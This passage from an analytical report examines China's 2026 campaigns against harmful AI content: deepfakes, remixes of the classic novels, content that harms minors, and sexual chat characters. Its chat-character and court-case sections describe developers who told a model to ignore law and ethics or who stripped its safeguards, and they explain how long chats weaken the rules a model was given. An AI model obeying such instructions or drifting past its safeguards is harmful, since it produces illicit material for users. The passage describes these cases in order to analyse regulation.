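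The April notice also covers images made "with public figures without permission". Read literally, that includes a fan who generates a picture of himself with a singer and shows it to his friends. Officials are presumably more concerned about cases like the special-effects creator who put himself into romantic scenes with a famous actress in 2023. OECD's *AI Deepfake Video of Celebrity Sparks Legal and Social Backlash in China* (2023) reports that the videos caused wide controversy and that fans assaulted him.

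The argument for requiring consent is strongest for clips like a fake kiss, which can humiliate the actress even if everyone knows it is fake. It is weaker for a clip that makes a tycoon sing about his own tax bill, because requiring permission would let the target of a joke block it. Neither the notice nor the CAC's examples distinguish between these two kinds of clip.

### Lookalikes

Lookalikes are a difficult case because the resemblance may be unintentional. Characters in the AI drama *Chinese Legend: White Snake*, shown on Zhejiang television, resembled the actors Xiao Zhan and Wang Yibo. The actors' studios took legal action, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Faces in Chinese Short Drama Spark Portrait Rights Infringement Controversy* (2026).

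Wang Jun told Legal Daily that a character can infringe portrait rights if it is similar enough for the public to connect it with a specific person. He added that the creator is not automatically excused when an AI model produced the face at random. This test is sensible for film stars, whom millions of people can recognise, but harder to apply to someone with 5,000 followers, whom the general public would not recognise.

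Bloggers, including models and enthusiasts of traditional Chinese dress, complained that the AI drama *Peach Blossom Hairpin* had copied their faces, outfits and make-up (Cao, *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights*, 2026). Hongguo, the ByteDance platform that carried the series, reviewed it for 72 hours and asked the producer for proof that it had used the material properly. The producer had none, so Hongguo removed the series and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days, according to TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026).

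Asking the producer for records is fairer to little-known people than asking them to prove that the public recognises them, but it burdens honest producers, who may not be able to show where a randomly generated face came from. Some scholars want to set aside portrait law's fixed categories in these cases. One suggests, in a Southern Metropolis Daily article, first assessing how much value a digital likeness creates, then deciding who should share in it and what rights they need. That could help divide the income from a licensed double, but it offers little to a blogger who does not want to appear in the drama.

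### The dead

Because a dead person cannot consent, Article 994 of the Civil Code lets the spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of the dead person's name, portrait or reputation. Other close relatives can sue only if none of these survive. In March 2024, the father of Qiao Renliang, a singer who died in 2016, asked people who had made AI videos of his son to take them down because the family had not agreed.

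Family consent makes a lawsuit much less likely, but it does not make every use proper. Suppose a son licenses a clone of his late father, a well-known doctor, to advertise a supplement, and the widow objects. Article 994 does not rank her below the son. Viewers may also believe that the doctor recommended the product while he was alive, and the son cannot consent on their behalf to being misled. Neither problem arises when a daughter uses a clone of her late mother's voice to read an old letter at a family dinner.

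The April notice prohibits "improper" resurrection of the dead but does not define "improper". Zhang Zizhong, a media researcher at Zhejiang University, told Legal Daily that recreations of the dead need different treatment from original characters and from doubles of living people, because the rights and ethical issues differ. Any wishes the person left would be an obvious starting point, but Article 994 does not mention them.

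### The privacy cost of the libraries

A platform looking for cloned celebrities has to measure every face in the videos it checks, including those of children, passers-by and people at a protest, and compare it with a library of celebrities' faces. The platform could delete the measurements of a face as soon as it finds no match. If it keeps them, it gradually builds a record of who appeared in which video.

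The same system that protects actors could search for anyone else whose face was added to its library, such as a banned blogger in the background of a friend's video. The platforms that hold these libraries answer to the regulator that orders such bans, though the campaign reports contain no evidence that this has happened. The harm from a leak would also be hard to repair, because people cannot change their faces or voices as they would a password.

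The CAC's September report describes no safeguards for the enlarged libraries. Outsiders do not know whose faces the libraries hold, whether those people agreed, how long the platforms keep the data or who may search it. In its October notice, Tencent promises to improve its recognition of AI content but does not mention how it handles face data. Some general rules do apply, including regulations on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, that require companies storing the faces of 100,000 people to register with the authorities.

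YouTube takes a narrower approach. Its likeness detection looks only for people who have signed up, so it doesn't protect anyone else, and only adults who own or manage a channel can sign up. They see the possible matches and decide whether to request removal, so a parody can stay up if its subject doesn't mind.

Opting in creates a privacy risk, because a company must verify the identity of the person asking for protection. iFeng Tech reports that ByteDance's guidelines for registering characters in AI dramas require the producer to submit the identity number and photographs of any real person behind a character, and require that the person know about the application. The producer then holds more information than someone would need to clone the performer's face. The platform could lower that risk by having performers confirm their consent to it directly, without sending their documents through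 the producer.

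## Altered classics and low-grade AI content

The CAC's list of September examples begins with four accounts, one each on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat. Their owners used AI to alter *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a novel about the wars around the fall of the Han dynasty, and *Journey to the West*, in which the Monkey King escorts a monk to India. According to Xinhua, they overturned the personalities of major characters and invented crude, lurid plots to attract traffic. The CAC's heading for these cases also includes "digital swill", its term for low-grade AI content in general.

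Few adults would mistake such a clip for news or for the original, so moderators have to judge whether it is in good taste and how it treats the story.

### What the videos show and how they earn money

In *Three Kingdoms*, the physician Hua Tuo treats the general Guan Yu's poisoned arm by cutting it open and scraping the bone. In an AI version, he uses a chainsaw. People's Daily (2026) also describes clips in which Guan Yu fires a machine gun at the first sign of an argument, the monk and his disciples from *Journey to the West* become gang bosses, and Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, boxes with the boy she loves instead of weeping. Some clips are much gentler. In one, the Monkey King and two demons sing rock songs in a recording studio, and the newspaper praised the clip as inventive and faithful to the original.

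Makers of altered videos often borrow the look of a well-known television series. They can give a video model a still from the series and a sentence or two describing the new action, then use another tool to produce the voice and match the lips. People's Daily reports that this took specialised software and a custom workflow a few years ago. Video sites now have many tutorials that promise to teach the method in three minutes.

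The income comes mainly from traffic, which favours making many videos. ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises fieldwork among makers of viral AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025. They copied formats that had already gone viral, tested variations, dropped the failures and ran accounts on several platforms. A typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is roughly A$12 to A$32 per video, which gives makers little reason to spend hours on each one.

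The fieldwork covered viral AI video in general, including "pet dance motorcycle" clips, but the same economics favour altered classics. Viewers recognise Guan Yu within a second and can understand a clip of him with a machine gun without any explanation.

*'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) found that other people earn money by teaching the method. In 2026 a couple were reportedly making 2 million yuan (about $275,000) a year from a WeChat account with AI-written articles. According to City News Service's *WeChat Tightens Curbs on AI-Generated Content After Viral Income Claim* (2026), most of that came from 299-yuan deposits paid by users or trainees. Even just over half of that income would amount to more than 3,300 deposits a year.

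### The broadcasting regulator's drive

The National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which regulates television and online video, acted against altered classics well before the CAC's 2026 campaign. It issued its first notice in December 2024, after a wave of clips that included one of the strategist Zhuge Liang eating a durian mid-battle. Sixth Tone described the clips as light-hearted and popular, but the authorities called them a "desecration" of China's cultural heritage. In the notice, the NRTA told platforms to set up workable review procedures and adjust their recommendation algorithms to show infringing clips less.

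A month-long campaign followed, starting on 1 January 2026. It covered videos based on television versions of the Four Great Classical Novels (the three already mentioned and *Water Margin*), dramas on historical and revolutionary themes, and portrayals of heroes and role models. Platforms had to remove clips that seriously departed from the original's spirit and characters, promoted violence or vulgarity, or conveyed distorted values (CGTN, 2025). The campaign also targeted distortions of Chinese culture that could mislead viewers about history or national identity, as well as disturbing remakes of children's cartoons.

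Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts during the campaign, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). By 31 March the wider effort had removed nearly 29,000. Platforms removed over 5,000 in the first week, according to a headline carried by Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). If all these totals count from 1 January, platforms removed more than 700 videos a day in January but only about 100 a day in February and March. Makers may have given up, or platforms may have searched less thoroughly. The CAC put altered classics on its own list in April, so officials evidently did not think the problem was solved.

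The NRTA's total of nearly 29,000 videos is about 0.5 percent of the 5.61 million items that the CAC reported for phase two. But the NRTA counted only videos based on screen works, while digital swill can be almost anything made with AI.

### What counts as digital swill

Xinhua's English summary of the April notice defines digital swill as material with muddled logic, harmful values and distorted cultural narratives. The CAC also uses the term for content that is simply empty. Moderators working separately would probably agree on some of these faults much more often than on others.

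Incoherence is the easiest to recognise. Both moderators can see that a general's armour changes between shots, or that a reply has nothing to do with the question. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) found that when people marked up passages of AI writing, their yes-or-no judgements of "slop" were somewhat subjective but correlated with coherence and relevance. The study found no reliable way to automate the judgement fully, and its results may not apply to video. A moderator who looks only for muddled logic will also remove deliberate nonsense, such as a good absurd joke, along with bad scripts.

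Whether a video is empty depends much more on the viewer. MPR News (2025) reported a dispute over AI videos of kittens. Adam Bumas, who writes for a technology newsletter, saw no creative, expressive or educational reason for one of them to exist. Their maker, Mark Lawrence I Garilao, said that making AI videos was creative and fun. Moderators would disagree in the same way unless the platform gave them something to count, such as how many nearly identical clips an account had posted that week.

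Moderators can apply a rule about values consistently if their employer gives them a list, but the list changes with government policy. Consistent moderation doesn't help creators much if they can't predict what the list will contain. Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* reports that the CAC's Spring Festival campaign in February 2026 treated promoting views against marriage and childbearing as harmful. A comedy in which Lin Daiyu happily decides to stay single would have become riskier that month.

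"Distorted culture" covers both factual errors and matters of interpretation. Two moderators can agree that a helmet belongs to the wrong dynasty by comparing it with one in a museum, but they have no similar reference for deciding whether the Monkey King's revolt against heaven is heroic or childish.

The table applies these four tests to the chainsaw video, to the parody in which Zhuge Liang berates an enemy minister in fluent English, and to two hypothetical clips.

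| Clip | Incoherent? | Empty? | Wrong values? | Distorts culture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful AI version of a chapter of *Three Kingdoms* | No | No | Depends on the chapter | No |
| Zhuge Liang speaking English | No | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Hua Tuo with a chainsaw | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| A kitten asleep on a windowsill | No | Arguable | No | No |

Even a faithful AI adaptation of a classic can be risky. In chapter 19 of *Three Kingdoms*, a hunter who has no meat to offer the hero Liu Bei kills his own wife and serves her to him, and the hunter is later rewarded with gold. Few moderators would approve of the values in an accurate AI film of that chapter, which would include murder and cannibalism.

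The parodies show how much the NRTA's criteria depend on the interpretation of "seriously". People's Daily cited Zhuge Liang's English as an example of characters straying too far from the originals, yet it praised the Monkey King's rock song. Neither is in the novels, and it is hard to think of a rule that would separate them other than the reviewer's taste.

Moderators hardly need the term "digital swill" to remove the chainsaw video, since the 2020 Provisions already class bloody and horrifying material as harmful. The only ground for removing the kitten video is that it is empty. Removing it would protect nobody in particular, and a platform can recommend it less if it is dull.

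### Older rewritings

*Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* are themselves rewritings. *Three Kingdoms* makes Hua Tuo the surgeon who operates on the general Guan Yu because it makes a better scene, though the real Hua Tuo had died about ten years before the operation. *Journey to the West* gives a talking monkey and a pig as companions to a seventh-century monk who really did travel to India.

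Later writers treated the novels just as freely. *The Plum in the Golden Vase*, a sexually explicit novel written around 1600, expanded on an adulterous affair from *Water Margin*, and many scholars now consider it a masterpiece of Chinese fiction. In the early twentieth century, Wu Jianren sent the hero of *Dream of the Red Chamber* to a future with submarines. Stephen Chow's comedy *A Chinese Odyssey* (1995) turned the Monkey King into a lovesick bandit and became a cult favourite among mainland students.

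*AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026) quotes Zhu Ge, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, as saying that AI remixes do not differ fundamentally from past adaptations and remakes. She says what matters is whether the people behind them infringe rights or disrupt public order.

That seems right for the content of the stories, but AI clips reach their audience differently. People who bought a ticket for Chow's film knew the jokes were his, and they saw new actors. An AI clip can show the familiar cast of the television series and appear in a feed between two genuine extracts. The volume has also grown. Before AI, fans who recut and redubbed old series worked slowly and usually knew the dialogue by heart. Someone who now makes 50 videos a week with AI may never have read the book.

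### Children and copyright

A father in Shaanxi surnamed Han told People's Daily that his 10-year-old son believed the warlord Cao Cao had fired a Gatling gun at Liu Bei, because the boy had seen it online. Han said that older spoofs had obvious joins and pasted-on faces, but the new ones look natural. Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that altered versions of traditional culture can easily confuse minors.

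This is plausible, but the evidence is one boy's case and an expert's opinion. Neither People's Daily nor Cao cites a study of how many children believe such clips or for how long, and Han could quickly correct his son's mistake. The argument is a good enough reason to keep machine-gun battles out of children's sections, where platforms must already exclude harmful content, but a much weaker reason to delete them for adults.

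Copyright is a firmer basis for removal. Zhu told People's Daily that anyone who uses original images from a series without permission infringes copyright, however short the clip and whether or not the owner loses money. The exceptions are narrow, such as quoting a work in a review. Pei Yue, a lawyer quoted by Cao, sees limited risk in using short extracts non-commercially for commentary or teaching. AI services can also be liable. In December 2024 a court in Changsha ordered a platform to pay 800,000 yuan (about $110,000) for offering an AI editing service that used clips from the drama *Joy of Life* without permission.

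Whether a remake infringes copyright does not depend on its quality, though. Chinese law protects a television series for 50 years after its release, so the 1994 version of *Three Kingdoms* is protected until the end of 2044. The novel is free for anyone to use, so a crude remake with newly designed characters may not infringe any copyright. Hobbyists who used AI to dress the 1994 cast in historically accurate armour may well have infringed the series' copyright, although a commentary in People's Daily praised their work.

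Owners may also prefer licensing altered versions to having them removed. Mango TV, a streaming service, gives creators licensed material and its own AI tools. If enforcement were left to rights holders, the owner of a series could allow some alterations and object to others, but a campaign takes that choice away.

Authors also have a right to protect their works from distortion, and Zhu pointed out that this right never expires. She considers it unsettled who should enforce it when a work has collective value, and suggested that public or representative bodies might sometimes have to. For *Three Kingdoms*, such a body would then decide what counts as a distortion.

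### Crowding out and the platforms' own rules

Human creators also complain that AI content, whatever its quality, crowds out their work. Chinese companies released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, 95 percent of them AI-generated, according to Sixth Tone. *From degradation to empowerment* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the spread of low-quality AI content as pollution in the content economy.

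Audiences can still find work made by people. Sixth Tone reports that the handmade short drama *ENEMY* passed 800 million views. But one hit is weak evidence about the other 6,400 or so, and a typical producer may be losing viewers while the best ones thrive.

Removing altered classics does little to solve this problem. The NRTA removed 29,000 videos, most of them presumably short clips. By comparison, more than 120,000 AI dramas were released in a single quarter. The government also wants the industry to grow. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes state media praising AI video as an economic stimulant and accuses the government of producing slop itself. Some AI dramas have attracted large audiences. *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, a monster melodrama, has more than 50 million views, according to The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* (2025).

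On 27 March 2026, WeChat barred public and service accounts from using AI or scripts to replace human authors. City News Service reports that the rule covers content that AI generates, rewrites or stitches together without meaningful human input, as well as automated bulk posting. It also bans promoting courses or services that teach these practices. Penalties range from reduced traffic to a permanent ban.

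WeChat already had a rule against low-quality, templated articles. Zheng (2026) explains in *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* that the new rule covers non-human creation even if the quality is good. Moderators now have to work out how much of an article a person contributed, instead of whether it is empty. Bulk posting leaves traces, such as 40 articles published at exact five-minute intervals, but a single article does not show whether its author spent an hour revising a chatbot's draft or pasted it in unread.

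According to *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li, 2026), Xiaohongshu also announced rules in March against using AI to create "non-authentic" content, with bans for the worst violations. Hongguo reviewed about 15,000 works in the first quarter and removed 1,718 series, 670 of them over improper use of AI material.

Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, removed more than 2.6 million pieces of low-quality AI content in 2025, Zheng reports. That is nearly half the total the CAC later reported for all platforms and targets in phase two. Platforms have commercial reasons to remove junk, since users who see too much of it may leave, so some of the removals in the CAC's totals would probably have happened without a campaign.

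### Who decides what a classic means

A rule against overturning characters also restricts arguments about history. Cao Cao is the great villain of *Three Kingdoms*, but many historians consider him an able statesman, and the writer Guo Moruo argued in 1959 that China should reverse its verdict on him. An AI film that showed Cao Cao as a reformer might be closer to the historical record than the novel is, but it would also overturn a major character, which is what the CAC accused the September accounts of doing.

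The commentary in *People's Daily* offers approved readings of all four novels. It says that *Three Kingdoms* promotes loyalty and that *Journey to the West* celebrates rebellion. A clip of the Monkey King storming a modern government office would fit that reading, but any platform would probably remove it.

The risk for makers is greatest with revolutionary history. Television dramas about wartime battles contain invented dialogue and scenes, but the NRTA's criteria protect their spirit and characters as if they were records of events. Cao quotes Pei telling Xinhua that distorting a hero's image may infringe rights to reputation and honour, and that serious cases involving martyrs can be criminal. Makers would be sensible to avoid showing a famous commander hesitating before an attack.

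The commentator, a writer on history, believes that the NRTA wants to guide AI remakes, not ban them all. Most of his examples of bad remakes are easy to condemn, such as a video that dresses the heroines of *Dream of the Red Chamber* as prostitutes. The NRTA could support his view by publishing a sample of the 23,000 removed videos, which would show how many resembled that one and how many were closer to the video of Zhuge Liang with a durian.

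## Violent and sexual content, and harm to minors

Chinese law is much stricter about pornography than about digital swill. Obscene material is illegal for adults as well as children, and people who make or spread it for profit can go to prison. Since 2025, courts have applied these laws to developers of AI services. The rules on violence are looser and depend more on who is likely to see it.

The CAC's September examples include accounts that posted horror and violence in bulk, accounts whose videos harmed or degraded children, and sites with sexual chat characters.

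### Horror and violence

Four accounts, one each on Bilibili, Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat, posted batches of AI-generated images that were eerie, frightening, violent or vulgar. The list carried by Xinhua has no further details, so it is unclear how graphic the images were.

Gore that merely upsets viewers counts as harmful, not illegal, so what matters is who sees it. Many adults enjoy horror, and ghost stories are a respectable genre in Chinese literature. But unlike a cinema, a feed can play ten seconds of a horror film to someone who was watching recipes and never chose to see it. Mainland China has no formal age ratings for films, so platforms have no existing category for material that suits adults but not young children.

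Bulk posting makes this worse because every additional clip could be recommended to the wrong audience. A director who works with actors might release one horror short a month, while an account using a video model can post dozens of clips a day.

### How "toxic animations" reach children

Four other accounts, on Xiaohongshu, WeChat, Douyin and Kuaishou, had posted AI videos of children who were pregnant or fighting. They had also mass-produced what the CAC calls "toxic animations", as well as videos showing children in cruel or disturbing scenes.

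A young child who watches such a video may have nightmares or copy what it shows. The CAC also objected that the videos mocked and degraded children, an objection that applies no matter who watches. Most of the children in the videos are presumably invented, so portrait law is little help.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, considers the disguise especially dangerous. In China National Radio's *整治AI毒动画、炒作网红儿童等乱象* (2026), he explains that makers attract children with characters they already know and reassure parents by labelling the clips as early education. Recommendation software then spreads them. A typical system works roughly like this:

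1. The software describes each video by its characters, title, tags and previous viewers.
2. It estimates how likely each user is to watch the video, based on what that user has watched before.
3. A child who has finished ten clips of the cartoon *Pleasant Goat* gets more clips with the same goats. A violent remake has the same characters, colours and tags, so the software rates it as a close match.
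4. If the child watches to the end, even out of shock, the software counts this as a success and offers the clip to similar users.

The clip can reach children without anyone at the platform deciding to show it to them. Many small children also watch on a parent's phone through an adult's account, so the platform doesn't apply its protections for minors.

Many children on a large platform will still see toxic cartoon clips even if the platform removes most of them. Suppose a child watches 40 cartoon clips a day and one in 1,000 is toxic. The chance of seeing at least one within a month is about 70 percent. If the platform removes nine out of ten toxic clips, the chance falls to about 11 percent. A section with only pre-approved cartoons would expose far fewer children, but small studios and amateur animators would have to wait for approval.

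Wu's proposals go partly in this direction. He would make minors' mode, a restricted version of an app, the default instead of an option. He would also have platforms stop linking borderline material to interest tags typical of children, and recommend videos more cautiously to accounts that seem to belong to a child. The last proposal requires platforms to guess users' ages from their behaviour, which means monitoring everyone more closely.

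Familiar characters can also help teach online safety. On 12 July 2026, Kuaishou launched a series of online safety videos with nine Chinese cartoon brands, including *Pleasant Goat and Big Big Wolf* and *Boonie Bears*, under the guidance of Beijing's cyberspace office (Kuaishou, 2026). Since Kuaishou already works with the brands' owners, it could ask them which accounts have permission to use the characters.

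### The July 2026 campaign

On 20 July the CAC announced a separate four-month Qinglang campaign to protect minors online. The campaign has two phases, the first timed for the summer holidays, according to the full notice carried by Xinhua.

The first phase covered posting, interaction between users, and marketing. Its AI targets included toxic animations, grotesque short dramas, chat characters with suggestive dialogue, and face-swapping services that teach children to get past facial checks. Most of the other targets did not require AI:

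- posts that encourage dangerous stunts such as choking challenges
- adults who claim to be looking for a female best friend and persuade children to send private photographs
- chat groups that offer "anime perks" and send children pornographic comics
- fake jobs as underwear testers, which lead children to pose for sexualised pictures
- coded advertisements for e-cigarettes

The second phase dealt with how platforms are set up. Platforms may not use recommendation models that encourage addiction or overspending, and they must review classic children's cartoons more strictly. Officials also planned to check whether children can easily leave minors' mode and whether the chat functions and keyboards on children's smartwatches contain harmful material. MLex's *China broadens child online safety campaign beyond content* (2026) describes this as extending oversight from harmful content to the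 technology that shapes how young people find and use it.

China Daily's *Campaign to protect children online* (2024) describes a two-month summer campaign against people who pretended to sell cartoons and games, then sent children to other platforms with pornographic and violent content. The "anime perks" groups of 2026 used much the same trick, so the 2024 campaign evidently did not end it.

The 2026 campaign should have finished around 20 November, but the CAC does not appear to have published overall results by early December. The September totals combine all seven targets, so they do not show separate results for violent and sexual content or harm to minors.

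### The rules that classify harm to minors

The July notice relies on rules that the CAC and seven other departments issued in January 2026 to classify online information that may affect minors' physical and mental health. 方 (2026), a media scholar at Beijing Normal University, writes that the rules define such information systematically, guide platforms and creators, and give regulators a firmer basis for their decisions.

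The notice mentions four categories from these rules: bad behaviour, bad values, improper use of minors' images and invasion of minors' privacy. A choking challenge would count as bad behaviour, and a staged video that makes truancy look admirable would count as bad values. An AI video of a pregnant child probably counts as improper use of minors' images, though a moderator could also classify it as bad values.

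Chen Qiang, who works on online protection at a children's legal aid centre in Beijing, told China National Radio that no standard yet defines the problem of "influencer children". The rules don't limit how often a child may appear in videos or specify what counts as profiting from a child. The July notice calls only for "reasonable" limits on appearances, so a parent who films a daughter's piano practice every evening can't tell whether that is too often.

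### How a chat character works

The last set of September examples named four sites or apps where several chat characters had obscene material in their covers, profiles and dialogue. Most such characters consist mainly of a description that the app gives to a general AI model.

A user typically creates a character by filling in a form with a name, a cover picture, a public profile, an opening line and instructions about the character's personality and way of speaking. *大模型被调成小黄文生成器* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, found that people share such descriptions on social media. These are often more than a thousand Chinese characters long and include a life history, a setting, a plot and demands about style.

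When somebody opens a chat, the app places the description and its own rules before the user's first message. Developers call these standing instructions the system prompt. The model reads them together with the conversation so far and writes the next reply. The app can filter the text at three points:

| Where the filter acts | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The cover, public text and instructions, before others can open the character | A harmless description that leads to sexual conversations |
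| Prompt | Each message the user sends | Slang, hints and requests spread over several messages |
| Output | Each reply the model writes | Sentences that are explicit only in context |

The sites in the September list had let through obscene material in characters' profiles and replies. Inspectors can find an explicit cover by browsing, but they have to chat with the character to check its dialogue.

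Long conversations are the hardest to moderate, partly because a scene can be violent or sexual without any single message showing it. A filter that rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives would catch more, but over 200 messages it would process 20,100 messages, compared with 200 if it checked each message once. A platform can save money by rereading only the latest 20 messages, but it may then miss a remark near the beginning that the user is 13.

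The model also tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. After a hundred flirtatious messages, an explicit reply fits that style better than a refusal, and the developer's original rules make up a much smaller share of the text than they did at the start.

Developers have known for years that users want sexual chat. In April 2023, the Chinese company MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content. Its product manager said 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operator of another chat app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors.

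### The AlienChat case

The developers of AlienChat, a companion app for young people, were the first in China to be sentenced to prison over an AI service's sexual output. They began work in May 2023, connected the app to a language model from outside China and released it that June. Users could create characters or chat with those that others had made public. The developers promoted popular characters in a ranking and rewarded the users who created them.

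Police arrested two people in April 2024 after a user's complaint. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to Yangtse Evening Post's *"国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案"二审宣判* (2026).

Investigators randomly selected 150 paying users and examined 12,495 passages from their chats. They classed 3,618 of the passages, or 29 percent, as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one such passage. The sample shows that sexual chat was common among paying customers, but it did not include the roughly 92,000 people who used the app without paying.

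The system prompt was central to the prosecution. According to *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, an account of the trial by the trade site ComplexDiscovery, the developers had written in the prompt that the model could produce explicit sexual content and ignore morality, ethics and law. They reviewed only the characters' backgrounds, not the chats between users and the model.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced the main developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Both appealed. Their lawyers argued that the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and more comforting, and that the foreign model was prone to explicit replies anyway. They asked that experts test whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornography.

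The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned to consider whether specialists should explain the technology. It held a second hearing on 21 May. On 3 December it delivered its final judgment, which changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged.

Officials had disagreed about the charge from the beginning. Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) sets out the sequence for one defendant:

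1. Police detained the defendant on suspicion of producing obscene material.
2. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating it, and for illegal use of information networks.
3. Police then recommended prosecution for producing it and for illegal use of networks.
4. Prosecutors went to court with a single charge, disseminating.
5. The trial court convicted the defendant of producing, and the appeal court of both producing and disseminating.

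Whether the developers were "producing" the replies is debatable because they did not write them. "Disseminating" is also debatable because each reply went only to the user who had asked for it in a private chat. Press reports on the final judgment do not include the court's reasons for combining the two terms. Perhaps the public characters and the ranking made dissemination easier to establish.

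### Two cases in Zhejiang

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reached a similar conclusion about a service that also produced images. The service's founder, surnamed Zheng, had been a leading AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. He and five others removed a model's safeguards and launched a chatbot on a foreign platform in January 2025. Users paid to chat with characters and spent points on obscene images.

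Xinhua reports that the service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Investigators sampled 12,500 of the still images and classed over 9,000 as obscene, along with more than 5,000 of the animated ones. The court convicted all six defendants of producing obscene material for profit, and nobody appealed.

In Jinhua, in the same province, people used an ordinary image generator and sold the results themselves. One of them, a former restaurant worker surnamed Chen, ran dozens of chat groups for fans of Chinese comics. Members voted on which character he should turn into pornography, and he sold the pictures for 5 to 20 yuan a set. The police investigated after a complaint from a customer who had paid 10 yuan for a "custom character comic".

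Prosecutors worked out the sellers' income by searching their payment records for typical prices such as 5, 10 and 15 yuan and excluding transfers from friends, according to 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026).

| | AlienChat | Yuyao | Jinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| People convicted | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Main output | Private text chats | Images made on request | Images sold in fan groups |
| Total income (yuan) | 3.63 million | About 170,000 | Over 160,000 |
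| Sentences | 4 years and 18 months | 3 years and 1 month to 3 years and 10 months | 8 months to 2 years, all suspended |

Income does not explain these sentences. AlienChat took in about 21 times as much as the Yuyao service, but the longest sentences in the two cases differed by only two months. The Jinhua sellers together earned nearly as much as the Yuyao group, and none had to go to prison. The Jinhua court judged each seller on their own sales, which averaged only about 23,000 yuan, and took into account that they had no criminal records, admitted guilt and handed over their profits.

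Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, argued that courts should be careful about relying on the number of images because AI can easily produce huge quantities. She also said sentences should reflect whether the material was public or stayed in a closed exchange, and whether the service produced it in bulk or on request. By that standard, a private chat service should face a lighter penalty than a seller who sends the same material to a large group, all else being equal.

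### Whether developers should answer for private chats

Zhu holds the developers responsible because they controlled the system. Users in the Yuyao case chose characters and typed requests, but the defendants had built the system and deliberately removed its safeguards. Article 9 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI supports this view by giving service providers the responsibilities of content producers. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer cited by ComplexDiscovery, adds that a chat may look private, but the model and platform behind it are open to the public. A company that wrote pornographic stories to order for 24,000 customers would still be selling pornography, even if no customer saw another's story.

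Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions why AlienChat's developers should be criminals for helping users who face no charge. The law can treat sellers more harshly than buyers, as many countries do with gambling, but there must be a reason to punish the seller. With gambling, the reason is usually that customers lose more money than they can afford. The published facts of the AlienChat case identify no comparable victim and do not include how many users, if any, were minors.

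The defence's claim about the foreign model could be tested by sending it the same user messages with and without the disputed instructions. If 29 percent of passages were obscene with the instructions and 25 percent without them, the developers' wording made little difference. If only 1 percent were obscene without them, the wording caused most of the obscene passages. Even if the wording made little difference, that would not excuse a company that saw what its app produced and kept charging for it.

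The prompt is good evidence of intent, because a developer who tells a model to ignore the law can hardly claim the result was accidental, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Closing the app and confiscating the income would have stopped the service, so the case for four years in prison depends on the general ban on selling obscenity.

Developers who make an honest effort to block sexual content are in a different position. In June 2026, Yicai reporters got explicit replies from several leading chatbots. If every such reply were a crime, most large AI companies would be guilty. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer interviewed by Yicai, suggests a more workable test. A company that has filters must keep them up to date, and it may be liable if it knows about a serious gap and leaves it open for a long time.

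### Undressing apps

Private use is a much weaker defence when the material shows a real person. An undressing app uses an image model to replace the clothes in an ordinary photograph with a naked body. Although the body is invented, the picture can still humiliate the person shown, and viewers may think it is real.

The CAC targeted AI undressing in its 2025 campaign and again in phase two of the 2026 campaign. The Civil Code requires consent for making a portrait as well as for publishing one. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph without her consent therefore infringes her rights, even if she probably never finds out because he keeps the image to himself.

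An app that only undresses people in photos has almost no legitimate use, so regulators lose little by closing it. General image tools are harder to regulate because they also have legitimate uses. Around the start of 2026, users of X used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases minors, into revealing images. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot. X said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal, but according to ComplexDiscovery, the block did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

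The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports on a study led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold, which found that technology companies can be prosecuted under German law if they tolerate such abuse. You's test for Chinese companies is similar, because a company's knowledge and response matter more than a single bad output under both.

### The measures on humanlike AI

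China's first rules specifically for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, midway through the campaign. The CAC and four other departments had issued them in April. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, so they cover virtual partners and AI counsellors but not customer service bots or office assistants.

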